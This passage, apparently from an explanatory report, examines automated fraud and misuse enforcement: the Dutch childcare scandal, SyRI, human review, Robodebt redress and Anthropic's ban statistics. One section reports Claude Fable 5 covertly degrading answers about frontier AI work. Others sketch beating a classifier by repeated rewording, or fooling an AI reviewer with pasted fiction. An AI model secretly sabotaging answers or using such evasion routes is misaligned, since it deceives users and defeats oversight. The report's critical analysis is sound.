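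One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and that this was discriminatory. The 2024 committee agreed that the department had not needed nationality to assess risk and had violated the right to equal treatment by using it. An applicant who was asked for more documents could not have discovered this from the request. She would have needed to know which indicators the model used, and how often it selected people like her compared with everyone else.

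The department also used a register of fraud signals, the FSV, which had no legal basis. Staff stopped or refused benefits because of entries that they did not routinely verify.

### What parents and judges were not told

According to the Tweede Kamer's committee, parents often could not defend themselves properly because the files they saw were incomplete, both when they objected to the department and when they appealed to a court. The department was supposed to answer objections within six weeks but sometimes took 18 months, and it regularly decided them without hearing the parents. It often stopped the allowance while parents waited, so some could no longer pay for childcare and risked having to give up work to look after their children.

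The tax authority also misled judges. Its representatives regularly told them that parents would get a personal repayment plan and so would not have to repay the whole sum, but those parents did not qualify for one. A judge who believed the representatives would have thought the demand much less harsh than it was.

Parliament was also poorly informed. In March 2017 a senior specialist in the benefits department wrote a memo that described the department's errors in the CAF 11 case and argued for compensation. Nobody passed the memo on to the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes. That September, a month after the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same case, Wiebes told the House there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later called this answer "idiotic". The House received the full memo only after a member of the inquiry read out its legal advice at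 a public hearing in 2020.

Some of the material was missing because of poor record-keeping, which the Dutch House of Representatives' committee found in every ministry it examined. But the committee also found that officials had supplied information selectively, in answers to parliament and in court files, to achieve a particular legal or political result. It did not say how much was missing for each reason, and the effect on parents with incomplete files was the same either way.

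### The courts' long deference

The courts knew about the all-or-nothing approach and accepted it, so secrecy does not explain everything. The Council of State repeatedly upheld the recovery of whole sums. The department had sought these rulings, and officials then treated them as proof that they had no choice. In late 2012 the minister, Frans Weekers, wanted to ask one group of parents only for their unpaid contributions. After another ruling that December, his officials told him that full recovery was the only legal option, and he gave in.

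The district court in Rotterdam departed from the strict approach several times, but the Council of State overturned every such ruling on appeal. Judges from several courts also raised the problem with the Council at an informal meeting. The Council responded only with another judgment that kept to it without further explanation.

The Council changed its mind in October 2019, shortly before the government agreed to compensate the CAF 11 parents. The law had not changed, and the Tweede Kamer's committee concluded that it had always left room for a milder reading. More openness would have helped parents contest accusations of bad faith and might have exposed the use of nationality years earlier. It would have helped a mother who really had missed part of her contribution much less, because the highest court could see how the department was treating her and allowed it.

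### How much of the harm came from the model?

The two inquiries give the risk model a smaller role in the scandal than other accounts often do. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), for example, describes a policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters, although most of the article is about failures of parliament and the courts.

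The 2020 committee could not settle the matter because its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality. It explained the ruinous debts without them, tracing the debts to the all-or-nothing approach the department had adopted in 2009, the action against whole groups of parents, and the label of malice or gross negligence. The 2024 committee examined the model and reported its findings under one of its six main conclusions, the one on privacy and equal treatment. The other five concerned badly designed laws, the treatment of mistakes as fraud, the failure of legal protection, financial pressure and the conduct of members of parliament.

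Neither committee quantified the model's share of the harm. The best way to estimate it is to imagine changing one part of the system at a time. If the department had picked applications at random, the burden would have fallen more evenly, but the parents it picked would have faced the same demands over the same small errors. If it had kept the model but recovered only what parents owed, it would still have discriminated against foreign applicants and burdened them with extra checks, but far fewer of them would have ended up with debts they could not repay. The model therefore helps explain which parents were harmed, but most of the severity was due to law and policy.

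### The ruling on SyRI

A Dutch court dealt with secrecy more directly in a case about another fraud-detection system, SyRI. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to link their records on people's work, taxes, housing, property and benefits. The software then searched the linked records for combinations that suggested fraud. If it found one and the case seemed worth investigating, the minister sent the bodies a risk report on the person, which they could use for up to two years.

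The government kept a register of these reports, and people could ask whether it contained one about them. But nobody told them individually that it did, so they had no particular reason to ask. The system also affected some places more than others. Between 2008 and 2014 the authorities used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects, and 19 of the 21 they completed focused on particular neighbourhoods.

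Civil rights groups, a trade union and two individuals successfully challenged the law behind SyRI in February 2020. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law did not strike the fair balance the Convention requires between that aim and the intrusion into private life. The court called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the law had no binding effect.

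The law gave people too little insight into the risk indicators and how the model worked, according to a summary by the University of Antwerp. The court saw a real risk that SyRI would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and that without this information nobody would notice. The claimants did not have to prove that this had happened. An enforcer that hides how its system works also hides the evidence its critics would need, and the court counted that against the government. The court ruled only on the law "in its current form", which left open the possibility of a more transparent version.

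### Why enforcers keep secrets

The best argument for secrecy is that offenders adapt to rules they can see. Joan's agency ignores differences under $500. If it published that threshold, a dishonest claimant could leave $499 of income off her declaration every month and hide $5,988 a year without triggering a flag.

A visible block on a chatbot reveals more, because the user can test it repeatedly. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of the possible wordings of a forbidden request. An attacker who sees each block can reword the request and try again. If his attempts are independent, he has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting through at least once in 20 tries. To cut that chance to 10%, the classifier would have to block about 99.5% of the wordings, which usually requires blocking many more harmless requests too.

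If the company instead weakens its answers without telling the attacker, he learns much less. He still gets about two good answers in 20 tries on average, but he has to work out which ones they are. A narrower classifier might then be enough, and it would flag fewer innocent people. In June 2026 Anthropic used this argument to defend a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

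Fable 5's other safeguards openly passed flagged requests to a weaker model. The hidden safeguard applied to requests about frontier AI development, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train the largest models. Anthropic already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it also worried about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker precautions.

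When the software detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but less well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure of this. Without telling the user, the company could alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or use a version slightly changed by extra training. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

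Even with numbers that small, the affected organisations would notice a lot of interference if they could see it. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their answers. AI developers are probably much heavier users than average, and if they sent ten times as much, the share would be about 3%. Neither figure is an error rate, because Anthropic did not say how many of the affected requests came from people who were breaking its rules.

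Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Unlike a refusal, which delays a researcher, a deliberately poor answer can end up in her work. Bad analysis from Fable 5 might lead her to drop a good chip design or publish a wrong comparison. The objection holds even if no one has found a ruined experiment, because an affected researcher would have blamed her own idea. Even people the classifier never flagged had reason to doubt the model's answers about related work.

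The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and what the company called apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress, but that result does not measure how accurate the answers were.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as to the secrecy. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic was reserving its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by contrast, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help rivals and treats only the concealment as a serious mistake.

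### The apology and the false positives

The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using Anthropic's API would receive a reason for each refusal. These changes addressed the objection to secrecy but not Howard's, because the restriction remained.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for first choosing an invisible safeguard. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can have a narrower target, which had let it launch quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic warned that users might now see more false positives. According to the revised system card, it had prioritized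 the robustness and coverage of its classifiers over their precision to release the model sooner.

The claim is plausible, as the example of the 20 attempts suggests, but Anthropic gave no false positive rate for either version. The rate for the hidden version would have been especially hard to check, because companies learn about many false positives from complaints, and people don't complain about sanctions they can't see.

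A count of false positives also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly flags ten researchers, and each loses 40 hours to a misleading answer. A visible one wrongly flags 200, and each loses an hour switching to another tool. The visible safeguard makes 20 times as many mistakes but wastes half as much time (200 hours instead of 400). These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour the hidden safeguard, but Anthropic needed a comparison of this kind to support its argument and did not offer one.

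Secrecy was probably also least effective against the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. A well-funded rival laboratory can run the code it receives, measure the result and compare it with another model's work. A student would find these checks harder, so she might have taken longer to notice the safeguard.

### What the argument justifies hiding

The fact that offenders adapt is a poor reason to hide a rule's existence. People must know about a rule to obey it or be deterred by it. Anthropic disclosed that it would weaken some answers, though the disclosure was deep in a 319-page document.

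The argument for secrecy is much stronger for a flag than for a sanction, at least for a time. If OpenAI had warned the operators of the covert influence campaign as soon as it grew suspicious, they could have moved to other accounts before investigators understood what they were doing. Secretly watching an account hides only a flag, but Anthropic also hid a sanction, because the weakened answer was itself the penalty. People need to know about a sanction once it begins to affect them, so that they can contest it and avoid relying on whatever the enforcer has given them.

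Enforcers can usually give the general reason for a decision and keep the details secret. Joan's agency can tell her that her income for March looks $600 too low without publishing its $500 threshold. Anthropic can name the category of a blocked request without listing the wordings that trigger a block. Secrecy is also pointless if offenders cannot easily change what the system looks for. Hardly anyone would change nationality to avoid a benefits check, so the Dutch tax authority could not have cited evasion as a reason to hide that indicator. Publishing it would mainly have exposed the discrimination.

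Enforcers have even less reason to hide the evidence from the person it concerns. Joan cannot change what her employers reported for March, and Daniel already knows what he typed about poisons. An enforcer may have to withhold details that would identify an informant or reveal another user's private messages, but it can disclose the rest.

An offender can learn almost nothing about how to avoid detection from an overall error rate. A tax cheat who learns that 36% of flagged claimants are innocent still does not know what triggers a flag. The rate at which a system misses offenders is more sensitive if it is broken down by method, because an attacker could see which method to try first. An enforcer could reasonably publish the totals and show the breakdown only to an outside auditor.

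## Human review before a sanction

A published error rate helps the public judge a system, but Joan and Daniel need somebody to notice the mistake before it harms them. The usual remedy is to have a person check each flag before the enforcer acts on it. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

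### Deciding afresh or confirming the flag

A reviewer can decide a case afresh or only confirm the flag. An official who only confirms it will check that Joan's declared total for March differs from her employers' total, then send the demand. One who decides afresh will phone the shop to find out what Joan earned in March, because the totals don't show it. Either way, the agency could truthfully tell an auditor that a human had reviewed her file.

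Human reviewers can confirm automated decisions very quickly. A ProPublica investigation, reproduced in testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025), reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The system let them reject claims without opening the patient's file, and one doctor denied roughly 60,000 in a month. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the resulting lawsuits misunderstood its process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that in March 2025 a federal judge let one of the lawsuits proceed in part.

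A reviewer with more time may still confirm too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, for instance by banning Daniel for his high score even though his draft chapters are in the same file. In an error of omission, she overlooks a real danger because the software did not flag it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen software make mistakes may stop trusting it even when it is right.

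A reviewer who decides afresh still weighs the flag as evidence, but she needs to know the detector's precision. Otherwise she may not realise that most of the people it flags can be innocent when the offence is rare.

### Experiments on correcting software

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, when the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. Some teachers were told that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI system had. When the work deserved an 8, teachers who thought the proposed grade came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.4 points from the fair one. The average error was about 0.3 points (22%) larger among teachers who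 thought it came from an AI. When the work deserved a 2, the stated source made no significant difference.

The harsh version is closer to enforcement, because a flag is also a judgement against someone. The teachers had all the information they needed, so missing information can't explain the result. The AI label caused only a small part of the remaining error. Even when the proposal came from a colleague, the average gap was nearly half of the original three points, which suggests that any proposed answer moves a reviewer's judgement towards it. The experiment used an invented student, and teachers might take more care with a real one.

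*Bias in the Loop* (Kern and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A company could easily discourage corrections by requiring reviewers to write a reason for dismissing a flag but only click to confirm it.

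*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which professional radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave an AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information when the two overlapped. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to combine them.

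### Where review helped

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and in August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program marked a case as a "mandatory screen-in", workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. A glitch gave the program some wrong inputs, so it sometimes showed the wrong score.

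De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 referrals from this period. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the program had marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Later home visits supported their judgement, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited and for 15% of the rest.

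The workers corrected some errors, but they still investigated most of the families the program had marked by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because there can still be risk when a score is below the cutoff. The researchers think the workers did well partly because they still had the call and the original records, and had learned to do the job without a score.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some of the families reported to them, chosen at random. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. This is strong evidence that software can help people decide. The evidence that people improve on the software is weaker,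 because no algorithm decided cases alone in the trial. The researchers had to estimate how it would have performed, and they concluded that the teams would probably have done better.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that requiring human oversight can make a bad system more acceptable without making it better. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, because lawmakers assume they can, the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency that could not get permission to cut benefits automatically may be allowed to use an algorithm if it promises that an official will approve each case. If the official catches few errors, the public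 has a false sense of security and the agency can blame her for the mistakes.

HMRC's child benefit exercise fits this description fairly well, because HMRC pointed to its staff's role in the suspensions when it denied having automated the decisions.

Green would rely on institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

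Much of the evidence against reviewers can fairly be criticized because it comes from people who had little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. But expertise is not enough. The Greek teachers were experts too, and Michigan later reversed 44% of the reviewed fraud findings that its own staff had handled.

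Another reply is that bad review is a reason to improve review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the power to prevent the harm, know when and how to do so, be in control of her own actions, and want to prevent the harm. Green could accept this, since an agency might satisfy his test by showing that its reviewers meet these conditions. Review can work, as his critics say, but Green is right that an agency should have to show that its review works before it counts a reviewer as a safeguard.

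### 1.2 million flags at three minutes each

The detector in the earlier chatbot example produced about 1.2 million flags, of which 1,080 concerned people planning serious violence. Reviewing the flags at three minutes each would take 60,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 1,500 people. If that many flags arrived every month, the company would need about 350 full-time reviewers. But three minutes is not enough to read thirty conversations about poison and several draft chapters. At half an hour per flag, reviewing them all in a week would take 15,000 people.

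At three minutes per flag, each reviewer would get through 800 flags a week, with fewer than one real planner among them on average. If she dismissed every flag unread, she would be right more than 99.9% of the time. She may therefore be more likely to stop paying attention than to trust the detector too much. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) models three ways people may change as they keep using an algorithm: they may follow it more, start to ignore its alerts, or learn when to rely on it. A one-off experiment like the Greek one can't show which of these happens to a moderator in her second year.

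Suppose the company has only 300 reviewers and wants to clear the flags in a week. It could cut the review time to 36 seconds per flag, but most reviewers could then do little more than confirm or dismiss on instinct. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green made a similar point about bans on Gmail accounts, where the human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

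The company could instead keep the three minutes and review only the 240,000 flags with the highest scores. If it takes no action on the other 960,000, it will miss any planners among them. If it bans the users behind them by default, hundreds of thousands of innocent people will lose their accounts without review. Letting a backlog build up postpones this choice, but it leaves dangerous users active, or innocent ones suspended, until somebody reviews their case.

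Organisations that receive reports about child abuse have to sort them in much the same way. NCMEC, the American clearing house, classed about half of all reports in 2023 as merely "informational", according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Reporting by Online Platforms*. Police then have to choose which of the rest to pursue. According to an article in Lawfare, officers believe they waste time on reports they should have put aside and overlook important ones that look minor.

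### An AI reviewer

A language model could work through the queue without 1,500 new staff. It can read all of Daniel's conversations and his draft chapters in seconds, connect his questions to the nurse in his plot, and write down its reasons. Boredom also won't make it less careful by the 800th file. If it dismissed 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, about 61,000 flags would remain, and the same 60,000 hours of review would allow almost an hour for each flag instead of three minutes. But it would also dismiss 108 planners, and no person would look at their files.

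Like any second check, an AI reviewer adds much less if it shares the first detector's errors. It could even make those errors harder to correct, because a person reviewing the case of a wrongly flagged novelist would see that two systems had already flagged him. Dangerous users could also exploit a consistent fault more easily than the varied mistakes of 1,500 human reviewers. For example, if the AI reviewer too readily clears conversations that contain fiction, someone planning real harm can paste in a few pages of a novel to get past it.

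Written reasons make a decision easier to check, but they can also make a wrong one more convincing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

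AI companies have published little about how often AI reviewers agree with experts on misuse, so the available figures come from other fields. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, a model was 95% accurate at sorting medical exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. Most of its errors were in one category, a weakness the 95% figure doesn't show. Teachers tended to follow the model's suggestions and became more accurate as a result, so deferring to software can help when the software is usually right.

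Even 95% overall accuracy on misuse flags would be hard to interpret, because that measure means little when people who are actually planning harm are so rare. A useful test would report separately the share of flags experts upheld that the AI also upheld, and the share of flags they dismissed that the AI also dismissed.

### What a reviewer needs

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. A reviewer can recognise a chessboard in a few seconds but needs much longer to judge whether Daniel is really writing a novel. If the company can't give every flag that much time, it can still reserve it for cases that might lead to a ban or a referral.

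Extra time helps little without evidence beyond the flag, such as the calls and records that the Allegheny workers had. A moderator should read the whole conversation and record a provisional view before the software shows her the score. This should reduce the score's influence on her judgment, and it gives the company a record of how often she changes her mind after seeing it.

She also needs the authority to dismiss a flag, in practice as well as on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first without being told to. The EDPS describes a study of about 1,400 recruitment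 and lending professionals who were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than a discriminatory one's, and who tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

Reviewers need feedback on their mistakes, but their work rarely provides it. A company can add old cases with known answers to a moderator's queue without telling her which ones they are. Eight a week would take up 1% of her time and test her about 400 times a year.

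The company should then tell the reviewer directly which cases she got wrong, because people do not always learn from results alone. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. In one version, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors failed to notice even though they saw the results.

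## Redress: appeals, correction and compensation

Appeals give an enforcer feedback without it having to look for it. If Joan shows her agency that the shop filed her wages late, an official who would otherwise never have reopened her file learns that the flag was wrong. For Joan, the appeal begins the process of redress, which means correcting a wrong decision and repairing the harm it did.

Redress has six parts. Suppose an agency demands $600 from Joan because her wages were filed under the wrong month. She needs notice, which is a letter explaining the demand, the reason for it and how to dispute it. She also needs a route of appeal she can use without a lawyer, and an independent decider who did not make the demand and gains nothing by upholding it. If she wins, restoration cancels the debt and returns the instalments the agency has already taken. Compensation covers what a refund can't,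 such as the late fee on her rent and months of worry. Finally, the agency must correct the system by finding everyone else affected by the same error and stopping the program from flagging them.

A person who appeals also needs protection while she waits for a decision. If the agency keeps deducting money during the appeal, she could lose her flat even if she wins. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia, which now pays Australia's benefits, should generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it.

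### Winning appeals without changing the scheme

An agency can lose every appeal and still keep most of the money it wrongly collected. Suppose a fault in an agency's program creates 10,000 false debts of $600 each, and everyone pays. If 5% of the people appeal and all of them win, the agency gives back $300,000 and keeps $5.7 million. The 500 people who appealed have had a fair hearing, but the other 9,500 are no better off, and the agency has little financial reason to fix the program.

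Much the same happened in Australia, where Robodebt calculated debts by averaging people's income. Claimants could take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could re-examine the facts and replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal's president, Kyrou (2024), reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022 its first level made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as proof of a debt and about 114 that accepted it. The scheme had asserted debts against some 433,000 people, so only about one in 1,000 obtained a decision that questioned averaging.

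Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, made one of the clearest of these rulings in March 2017. He put questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two of his questions unanswered, and sent written submissions that did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaging was unlawful. The department decided it had no grounds to challenge him, so that claimant won. But it went on averaging other people's income, and it did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although its duties as a litigant required it to. Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

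The department could do this because first-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal to the second level would usually have produced a public ruling, but the department never brought one. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against appealing one case included a warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". By accepting each defeat, the department kept other people who received debt notices from learning that the tribunal had already rejected the same calculation.

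In its defence, the department could point out that the tribunal's members disagreed with one another and that their rulings did not bind it in other cases. But the 114 decisions in its favour are weak support, because the Royal Commission found that they were made without considering the relevant law. An agency that honestly thinks the law is unsettled can also appeal and have a court settle it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021 as saying that the government could have avoided the hardship by either heeding the tribunal or appealing.

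The government did not renew Carney's tribunal appointment in September 2017. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. Carney then criticised the scheme in a journal article. That article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to ask outside solicitors for advice. Their draft advice of August 2018 concluded that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

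A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, it can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, but publishing a ruling does not force an agency to follow it. In October 2024, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review debts affected by another method of dividing income between fortnights. It said it would apply its own reading of the law, although the old tribunal had cast doubt on that reading in August. This time the department announced the disagreement publicly, so the people affected could find out about it.

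### Three compensation schemes

Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands eventually paid people they had wrongly pursued. The Australian average below is calculated as if every registered claimant were eligible, and the Michigan average does not account for legal fees.

| | Australia | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A$475 million, on top of refunds and an earlier A$112 million | $20 million | Just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 |
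| People | About 125,000 registered | 3,206 claimed, of 8,205 eligible | 43,753 recognised as victims |
| Average per person | About A$3,500 | About $6,200 | About €40,400 |
| Latest position | Fixed payments due between October 2026 and March 2027; individual ones from mid-2028 | Payments due in early 2024 | Government aims to finish by the end of 2027 |

The amounts differ so much partly because the debts also differed. Australia had recovered about A$2,000 per person, while some Dutch parents faced demands of more than €100,000.

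#### Australia

Australia's first Robodebt settlement paid people amounts similar to the interest they could have earned on the money they had repaid, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. The payments came in September 2022, after most of the refunds, and Community Legal Centres Australia called most of them nominal. Claimants had agreed to the settlement without seeing thousands of documents that the Royal Commission later made public. In 2024, two claimants used these documents to seek an appeal against the settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government then agreed to pay more, so secrecy had delayed compensation as well as appeals. The court approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

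Under the Robodebt settlement, anyone who repaid money on an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without supplying evidence. People who repaid nothing, and some whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what the government had recovered, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. A claimant who wants more can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. People who answered the department's letter with their own income details and received a debt based on those get nothing, even though they too had to search for old payslips.

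SBS, an Australian broadcaster, put the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, less than a third of the people against whom the scheme had raised debts. Those who did not register by May 2026 get nothing more. The average payment of A$3,500 is calculated after deducting A$35 million for the company that financed the lawsuit and some smaller amounts. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in August that the company had appealed over its share, which comes out of the same fund. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October, individual payments should begin in mid-2028, by which time someone who received a false debt in late 2016 would have waited nearly 12 years.

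#### Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency at first estimated that MiDAS, its automated fraud system, had affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. Claimants sued in 2015. Because people had only six months to bring this kind of claim against the state, the Michigan Supreme Court in 2019 limited the case to those whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. Anyone whose wages the agency seized in 2014 was therefore excluded from the settlement, although the agency's own review of its fraud findings may have refunded them. Of the 8,205 people still eligible, 39% filed a claim.

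In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the claimants' lawyer said that everyone who filed a claim would receive more than they had lost, with substantial extra sums for anyone who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation.

The same agency later agreed to pay $55 million over a different failure. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* reports that the settlement covers money the agency collected between March 2020 and April 2024 without following the proper process. Claim Depot's *State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency $55M Settlement for Improper Collection Claims* lists among those eligible people who had an appeal pending at the time and people whose appeals the agency never processed or later deleted. Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings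 in 2015, but years later an appeal still did not reliably stop the agency from taking a person's money.

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch government was much more generous to parents it had wrongly pursued over childcare benefits. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, regardless of their losses, and about 60% received exactly that amount after a full assessment. The recovery operation, which also deals with parents' debts and provides practical support, had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. These figures come from the government's answers to parliament of 18 March, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

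A flat sum spares parents from proving losses that go back ten years or more, but it overpays some of them and gives people who were not victims a reason to apply. The government therefore had to screen almost 70,000 applicants. The quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. These false negatives made up about a third of all recognised victims. When a member of parliament asked what this meant for the reliability of the first check, the government only repeated the number.

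The compensation agency was also slow. Judges gave it 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them (79%). By the end of 2025 it had finished nearly all the full assessments, but 8,703 objections were still open. About 19,000 parents had asked for compensation beyond the standard amount, and the agency had settled roughly 3,300 of these claims.

Compensation also cannot undo every harm. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* reported in 2024 that courts had removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal. It is unclear how many of them would have stayed at home without the debts. Of 722 families who had asked for help, 30 had won longer visits, and in 23 cases the children were living at home again.

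### What Anthropic's appeal figures measure

A ban by an AI company usually does less damage than a false debt, but bans are far more common. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The next table compares this with Anthropic's figures for the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
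| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of bans reversed | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Neither 0.37% nor 10.6% measures the share of bans that were wrong. If 1% of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes, and every reversal corrected one, Anthropic would have corrected 37% of its 114,000 mistakes. If 10% of the bans were mistakes, it would have corrected fewer than 4% of them. The published figures are consistent with both error rates.

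Appeals can't reliably show how often bans are wrong, because the people who appeal may not be typical of everyone banned. Someone who opens hundreds of accounts with a script will probably abandon them once they are closed, while a programmer who needs Claude for her job will appeal. This would make bans look less reliable than they are. But appealing takes a guilty user almost no effort, and some innocent users will move to another chatbot instead, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is stronger.

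Anthropic also judges appeals against its own decisions. According to its help page, a banned user can log in and fill out a form to have the Safeguards team investigate further. That team also designs the detection systems. If its reviewers apply the same mistaken rule on appeal, they will uphold the ban, and the figures will count it as correct. Anthropic also warns that replies may be slow, so some of the 398,000 appeals may have been undecided when it published its totals. If only half had been decided, the success rate among those would have been about 21%.

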